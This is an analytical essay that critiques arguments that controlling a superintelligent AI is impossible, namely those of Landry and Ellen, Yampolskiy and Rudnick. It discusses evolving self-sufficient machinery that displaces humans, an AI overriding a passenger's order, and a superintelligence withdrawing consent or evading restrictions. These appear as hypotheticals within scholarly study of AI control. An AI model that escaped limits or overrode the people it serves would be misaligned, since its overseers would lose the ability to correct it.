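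By AGI, Ellen means machinery that learns across many areas and can operate, maintain and replace all its own parts without people. To stay safe, it must not destroy the conditions that people need to survive. According to Ellen, any method of control has to repeat five steps:

1. Detect what is happening through sensors.
2. Build a model of the environment from those readings.
3. Simulate how the machinery's effects will spread.
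4. Compare the predicted effects with reference values for human safety.
5. Correct harmful effects by acting on the environment.

Each of the five steps has limits. Sensors miss faint or distant effects, and any model is simpler than the world it describes. Simulations fail on chaotic processes, people disagree about how to weigh effects, and corrections take time. Ellen argues that these gaps compound. For example, if each step handled 90 percent of the effects that matter, and the gaps were independent, all five together would handle only about 59 percent.

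Ellen accepts that control is never complete and asks whether more control is possible than is necessary. This is the right question, but his explanation doesn't measure either amount. People can sometimes bound a total without predicting the details, as with the pressure of a gas. Landry and Ellen would need to show that human survival depends on effects that nobody could summarize or limit in this way.

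Ellen defends two conclusions. "Uncontainability" means that nobody can establish a valid statistical guarantee that the risk of human extinction from AGI stays below an acceptable level. "Convergence" means that the probability of extinction approaches certainty as long as AGI persists. He thinks uncontainability alone is reason enough never to build AGI.

### Machines that evolve

Landry and Ellen's reason for convergence is what they call substrate-needs convergence. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introduction to the theory, says that it applies to AI systems extensive enough to form a fully self-sufficient machine ecosystem. The argument runs roughly as follows:

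1. Machine parts wear out, so a self-sufficient system has to keep producing new ones.
2. The parts vary, because the system learns new software and changes its hardware.
3. Some variants happen to affect their surroundings in ways that help them survive or get copied, and these variants become more common.
4. Machines and people need different conditions. Chip factories melt silicon at more than 1,400°C, for instance, while people need moderate temperatures, water and oxygen.
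5. The system can't detect and correct all these effects, so the environment gradually becomes better for machines and eventually uninhabitable for people.

No machine has to want this outcome. Ellen compares it to the evolution of feathers, which began as hair-like growths on small dinosaurs that had no plan to fly. He also points out that a simpler creature can evolve to exploit the abilities of a more capable one. For example, *Toxoplasma*, a single-celled parasite, makes infected rats lose their fear of the smell of cats. When a cat eats an infected rat, the parasite reproduces inside the cat.

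Error correction might make matters worse, since it removes the harmful variants it can detect and leaves the others to spread. Landry estimates that the process would destroy the ecosystem in less than 500 years. Ellen expects the process to be much faster than biological evolution because machines could copy software almost instantly and build new hardware in days or months.

One commenter accepted that machines' physical needs could influence their long-term behaviour, but didn't see why the result was logically necessary. Machines could use the rest of the solar system, for example. Ellen replied that this was like expecting an invasive species in Australia to move to another island. A population doesn't make a single decision, and any machines that stayed on Earth could keep spreading.

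The commenter then argued that intelligent beings can resist such pressures. Parents teach children to use a toilet, and most Hindus have refused to eat cows for many centuries even though the meat would be useful. Machines might likewise have an instinct against pollution or a culture of leaving the Earth alone, with layers of safeguards that would all have to fail at once. Ellen answered that cows and people need similar surroundings, and that virtually every machine would have to show restraint. He added that engineers can rely on layers of safeguards in aircraft because they know what has to stay safe, whereas AGI would keep changing in ways its original safeguards weren't designed for.

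Ellen is right that a few exceptions could matter. If one machine began copying itself without restraint and its descendants doubled every month, there would be more than a trillion after 40 months. But this assumes the other machines wouldn't stop them. A human body contains tens of trillions of cells, and selection within it favours any cell that divides without restraint. The body's defences usually keep such cells in check for decades, and most people don't die of cancer. Those defences evolved through hundreds of millions of years of trial and error, which is more than AI developers will have. The example still shows that control can hold back an evolving population for a long time without tracking every effect.

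Evolution also requires variations to be inherited. A chip that happens to last longer doesn't pass this on if the factory builds every chip from the same protected blueprint. People learn without rewriting the genes they give their children, and machinery might keep what it learns separate from the instructions for building its successors. But a self-sufficient system would probably have to improve its factories too, and some of those improvements would affect later machines. To prove convergence, Landry and Ellen would have to show that no arrangement could keep harmful inherited changes rare enough.

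The commenter concluded that the argument supported at best "practical unsolvability". Ellen replied that this would be enough to justify restricting AI development, but he still defended the stronger claim. He said that selection works on all of a machine's effects, while control reaches only a tiny portion of them, and that anyone who disagreed had to show that the forces of selection are simple enough for the machinery to model. Another reader thought that Ellen had asserted rather than proved that evolution would overwhelm control. This objection is fair, because the argument depends on whether the uncontrolled effects include enough dangerous ones, not just on how many effects are uncontrolled.

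*On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, a summary of Landry's work for general readers, makes the related claim that external alignment is "strictly impossible" in the long term. One reason it gives is that people would have nothing to offer machines that no longer needed them. A reader objected that this only restates the alignment problem. Machines that don't need people will look after them only if they care about them, so the argument has to show that developers can't make machines care. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, which Ellen helped to edit for accuracy, takes no position on the theory but recommends that people examine it properly.

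Landry and Ellen meet some of the conditions well. They say what kind of failure they expect, define safety as narrowly as human survival, and suggest a time horizon of decades to centuries. But their argument covers only self-sufficient machinery. A superintelligent agent that depended on people for chips and repairs could still be dangerous, and the argument doesn't show that people couldn't control it. Ellen expects companies to replace human workers until machines no longer need people. That may well happen, but a prediction about what companies will choose to do doesn't establish a limit on what anyone could build.

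### Yampolskiy's four kinds of control

Yampolskiy asks how humanity can remain "safely in control" while benefiting from a superior intelligence. He concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and accepts that people can fully control simple systems such as a program that plays noughts and crosses. He then considers four kinds of control, using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop:

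- Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place.
- Under aligned control, it works out that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and takes the passenger to a gym because it thinks the exercise would be beneficial.

Yampolskiy argues that none of these can provide both control and safety with 100 percent certainty. His argument against explicit control uses the contradictory order "Disobey!", which no AI can carry out. But people can relax the requirement and let the AI reject such orders without making anyone less safe.

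He argues against delegated control by considering an AI that does what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed. Those wiser people might have very different values from ours, so following their wishes could endanger people today. They might even decide that humanity should stop having children. This is a serious objection to giving an AI unlimited authority to act on such predictions. It doesn't apply to an AI whose recommendations people can reject, although people might come to accept all of them.

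Yampolskiy treats implicit and aligned control as compromises between the other two, each trading some safety for some control without guaranteeing either. He doesn't separately prove that these two kinds fail, although most practical proposals rely on them. He also concedes that people could give up some capability for more control, and that the resulting system might be very useful and "present only a limited degree of risk". If so, his argument does not rule out the narrower goal of building a less capable system that is useful and carries limited risk.

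Yampolskiy answers that anything less than 100 percent safety is insufficient when human extinction is possible, and that there is "no such thing as partial safety" for such risks. He is right that an extinction can't be undone and that nobody could learn from it. But a one in a billion risk is much better than a one in ten risk. Refusing to build AI wouldn't eliminate every risk either, because people would still face asteroids and pandemics, so a demand for zero risk would rule out every option. A more defensible requirement is that the total risk stay below a stated limit, but Yampolskiy's proof doesn't show that meeting this requirement is impossible.

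He also cites impossibility results from many other fields. One comes from W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer in the study of control systems, who observed that a regulator that works by correcting errors is "fundamentally incapable of being 100 percent efficient". If it kept the error at exactly zero, it would receive no information about what to correct. A thermostat, for example, turns on the heating only after the room has cooled slightly. The result rules out a perfectly constant temperature but not one that stays within half a degree.

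Yampolskiy argues that control requires solving several sub-problems that other researchers have proved unsolvable. He thinks the control problem is likely to have "fractal impossibility", with unsolvable sub-problems at every level of detail, because each safety measure introduces new weaknesses. If he is right, there is strong reason to doubt that dividing the problem would help. However, he doesn't prove that every method of control depends on solving those sub-problems, and many of the proofs, such as that of Rice's theorem, rule out only a solution that works in every case. A safety measure that introduces new weaknesses can also reduce risk overall.

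His own recommendations include a kind of decomposition. He suggests investigating collections of powerful but narrow AIs that people could control more easily one at a time, and that together might do much of what a general agent could do. This approach would still require the claim that controlling each AI is enough to control the whole collection.

### An argument from the definition of superintelligence

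A philosophy paper takes a more direct route. Rudnick (2019), in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, gives a ten-step argument that no possible world contains people who control a superintelligence. In outline, it is short:

1. A superintelligence is, by definition, more intelligent than every human.
2. Anyone who solves the control problem can limit what a superintelligence does.
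3. Anyone who can limit what a superintelligence does is at least as intelligent as it is.
4. If people solved the control problem, at least one person would therefore be as intelligent as the superintelligence, which contradicts its definition.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, so the argument depends mainly on the claim that only an equal or greater intelligence can limit a superintelligence. Rudnick knows that similar claims about other creatures are false. A parasitic fungus, for example, controls the muscles of ants, making them climb a plant and bite down on a leaf. The premise therefore applies only to superintelligences, and Rudnick admits that nobody really knows why they should be different.

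The main support for the premise is an analogy with chess. Nobody can beat the program AlphaZero in a fair game without being at least as good at chess. Rudnick compares control to a game about the whole world in which the laws of physics are the only rules. But a fair game of chess begins with equal armies, and developers don't have to give an agent an equal position. A beginner can learn in an afternoon to beat the strongest chess program with a king and two rooks against its lone king. Greater intelligence therefore doesn't guarantee victory from every starting position, though control may still be hard because a real agent might find resources that its developers overlooked.

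Rudnick considers two other objections. Developers could give an AI a goal before it becomes superintelligent, and it might keep that goal because changing it would make achieving it less likely. A superintelligence could also agree to the limits people ask for. Either possibility would refute the original premise.

In response, Rudnick restricts the claim to "significant" control, meaning a limit that exists only because of human intervention and lasts as long as the superintelligence does. Neither a goal nor consent guarantees such a limit, because a cosmic ray, for example, could change the goal by altering the machine's memory, and the machine could withdraw its consent at any time. This restriction replaces the claim that people can't limit a superintelligence with the much weaker claim that they can't guarantee a permanent limit. It also makes intelligence less relevant, since a cosmic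 ray could equally undo a limit set by another superintelligence.

Even the restricted claim isn't a logical truth. Suppose someone switches on a superintelligence, becomes frightened and cuts the power a second later, before it has done anything to prevent this. The limit existed only because of the person and lasted for the machine's whole existence, but the person wasn't more intelligent than the machine. This would be a useless way to run an AI, but one counterexample is enough to refute a claim about every possible world. The paper is more convincing as a warning that an agent may get around restrictions in ways its designers can't foresee.

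### Who has to prove what

Yampolskiy puts the burden of proof on people who say the control problem is solvable. He writes that computer scientists normally check that a problem doesn't belong to a class of unsolvable problems before they invest in solving it, and that nobody has published a proof that control is solvable. He would prefer a constructive proof, which would include a working method.

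He also quotes Yudkowsky's warning against declaring the problem impossible without studying it in detail. A claim of impossibility covers every approach anyone will ever think of, so a single success would refute it. Yudkowsky's examples of things wrongly called impossible include heavier-than-air flight, useful nuclear energy and travel to the Moon. He distinguishes a mathematical proof of impossibility from "I can't see any way to do that", and says he has used the word "impossible" in the second sense.

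Christiano, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, thinks that early failures are weak evidence that a problem is impossible. He adds that a proof of impossibility would be useful because it would help people agree not to build dangerous systems.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different decisions. Researchers can work on a problem without knowing whether it is solvable, and mathematicians often look for both a proof and a refutation of the same statement. It would therefore be reasonable to fund both attempts to solve the control problem and attempts to prove it unsolvable. Ellen proposes spending a few million dollars on attempts to prove it unsolvable. Funders had already spent tens of millions on research that assumes a solution exists.

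A developer shouldn't need an impossibility proof before deciding not to build a superintelligent agent. A regulator can keep a new aircraft design from carrying passengers without proving that it will crash, because the manufacturer has to show that it is safe. Similarly, the Paris Academy of Sciences sensibly stopped examining designs for perpetual motion machines in 1775, about 70 years before physicists established the conservation of energy, which rules out such machines.

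Yampolskiy is therefore right that people who want to build a superintelligent agent should have to justify it. But their failure to do so wouldn't prove that control is impossible, and none of the three arguments meets all the conditions for such a proof.

| Condition | Landry and Ellen | Yampolskiy | Rudnick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers every design | No, only machinery that maintains itself without people | No, gives no separate proof for implicit or aligned control | Claims to, but relies on an unsupported premise about who can limit a superintelligence |
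| Says whether failure is certain or unbounded | Yes, claims both | Argues mainly that perfect safety is impossible, which is weaker than either | No, argues that people can't guarantee a permanent limit |
| Shows that the errors are catastrophic | Argues that machines' physical needs conflict with human survival, but doesn't prove that the conflict is unavoidable | Only in part, since the order "Disobey!" is harmless | No, an agent without permanent limits might do no harm |
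| States a time horizon | Yes, decades to centuries, but without a derivation | No | Yes, the lifetime of the superintelligence |
| Survives a narrower safety target | Partly, since the target is already human survival, but people could choose agents that depend on them | No, accepts that less capable systems might carry limited risk | No, temporary or voluntary limits might be enough |
| Shows that no useful division exists | No | Suggests unsolvable sub-problems at every level, but doesn't prove it | No |
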